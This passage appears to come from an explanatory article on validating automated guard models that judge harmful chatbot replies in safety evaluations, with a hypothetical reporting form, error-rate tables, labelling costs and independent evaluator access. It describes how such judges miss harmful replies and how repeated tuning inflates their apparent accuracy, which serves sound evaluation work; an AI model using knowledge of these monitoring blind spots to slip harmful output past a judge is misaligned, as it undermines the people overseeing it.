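An evaluator who doesn't know the miss rate in advance should plan for a high one or estimate it first with a small pilot. Each group that gets its own error rate needs its own full sample. Two tested models and three harm categories make six combinations, so reporting a miss rate near 10% for each would take about 840 harmful replies, or 140 per combination.

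### The form filled in

A hypothetical evaluator uses an 8-billion-parameter guard model to compare two chat models, A and B, under attack. It expects about 20% of A's replies and 10% of B's to be harmful, and wants about 140 harmful replies from each.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judge | 8B guard model, exact files identified by hash; full prompt and three-category policy attached; flags at a probability of 0.5 or more |
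| Validation items | Random sample of the scored test with no filtering: 700 replies from A and 1,400 from B; 61% are plain refusals |
| Annotators | Three trained people per reply, majority label; Fleiss' kappa 0.68 before discussion |
| Confusion matrix and intervals | In the table below |
| Confidence calibration | Not measured, because nobody uses the probabilities beyond the threshold |
| Training overlap | Unknown; the guard's training data is secret, and a third of the requests come from a public list older than the guard |
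| Item-level verdicts | Released for all 2,100 replies, with the text of 60 withheld |
| Last validation | 1 November 2026; to be repeated if the judge, the policy or either chat model changes |

The counts might look like this, with 95% Wilson intervals in brackets. The category rows combine both models.

| | Misses | Miss rate | False alarms | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 14 of 140 | 10% (6–16%) | 28 of 560 | 5.0% (3.5–7.1%) |
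| Model B | 21 of 140 | 15% (10–22%) | 25 of 1,260 | 2.0% (1.3–2.9%) |
| Violence | 5 of 110 | 5% (2–10%) | 12 of 700 | 1.7% (1.0–3.0%) |
| Fraud | 10 of 100 | 10% (6–17%) | 16 of 650 | 2.5% (1.5–4.0%) |
| Self-harm | 20 of 70 | 29% (19–40%) | 25 of 470 | 5.3% (3.6–7.7%) |

In this sample, the judge flags 22.0% of A's replies and 10.3% of B's, while the true rates are 20% and 10%. B's score is close to the true rate only because 25 false alarms almost cancel 21 misses. If B's developer reduced the true rate to 2% and the error rates stayed the same, the judge would flag 3.6%. A reader with the form can work this out in advance and see that the judge's self-harm results are much less reliable than the rest.

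### Cost, gaming and dangerous text

The hypothetical evaluator needs 6,300 human judgments. At a minute each, these would take about 105 hours, which a large laboratory could easily manage but a student might not.

People can label fewer replies by reading every flagged one and only a sample of the rest. Suppose 200 of 10,000 replies are harmful, and a judge flags 278, of which 180 really are harmful. People could read all 278 and a random 1,000 of the other 9,722. They would know the number of false alarms exactly. But the 1,000 would contain only about two of the 20 missed replies, and an estimate based on two cases would put the miss rate anywhere from 3% to 28%.

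A second judge can flag replies that the first may have missed. The evaluator must still sample the replies that both judges passed, and weight each group by its size, so replies that both judges missed remain expensive to find. If an evaluator has very little money, the alternative annotator tests need only about 100 items and are better than no human check.

The risk of gaming is a reason to keep the validation replies private, as a held-out set, while publishing the counts, but outsiders then have to trust the labels. The set also becomes less reliable if the evaluator's own team uses it too often. Suppose the team tries 20 versions of a judge on the same 140 harmful replies, and every version truly misses 10%. If their errors are independent, the best-scoring version will appear to miss only about 5%. Using a fresh set for the final measurement solves this but requires more labels.

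An evaluator can withhold the text of replies that would help someone build a weapon and release only summary counts. Even a flawed summary can be useful, as the reconstruction of Said and Sani's validation table showed. But outsiders can't check whether the annotators were right, because they can't relabel disputed replies without the text. The evaluator may also have to keep very narrow categories secret or merge them with others.

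Outside validators can check the labels without publishing them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes this case for safety work in general. Because Anthropic considers some information too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, it has begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators must, among other things, have expertise and hold no equity in the company they assess. A validator with such access could draw its own random sample of replies, have people label them, and publish a confusion matrix for the company's judge.

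Access alone doesn't guarantee this. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and the independence of the field. An outside team would face the same labelling costs and might have to use its own automated judges, whose error rates it would also need to publish.
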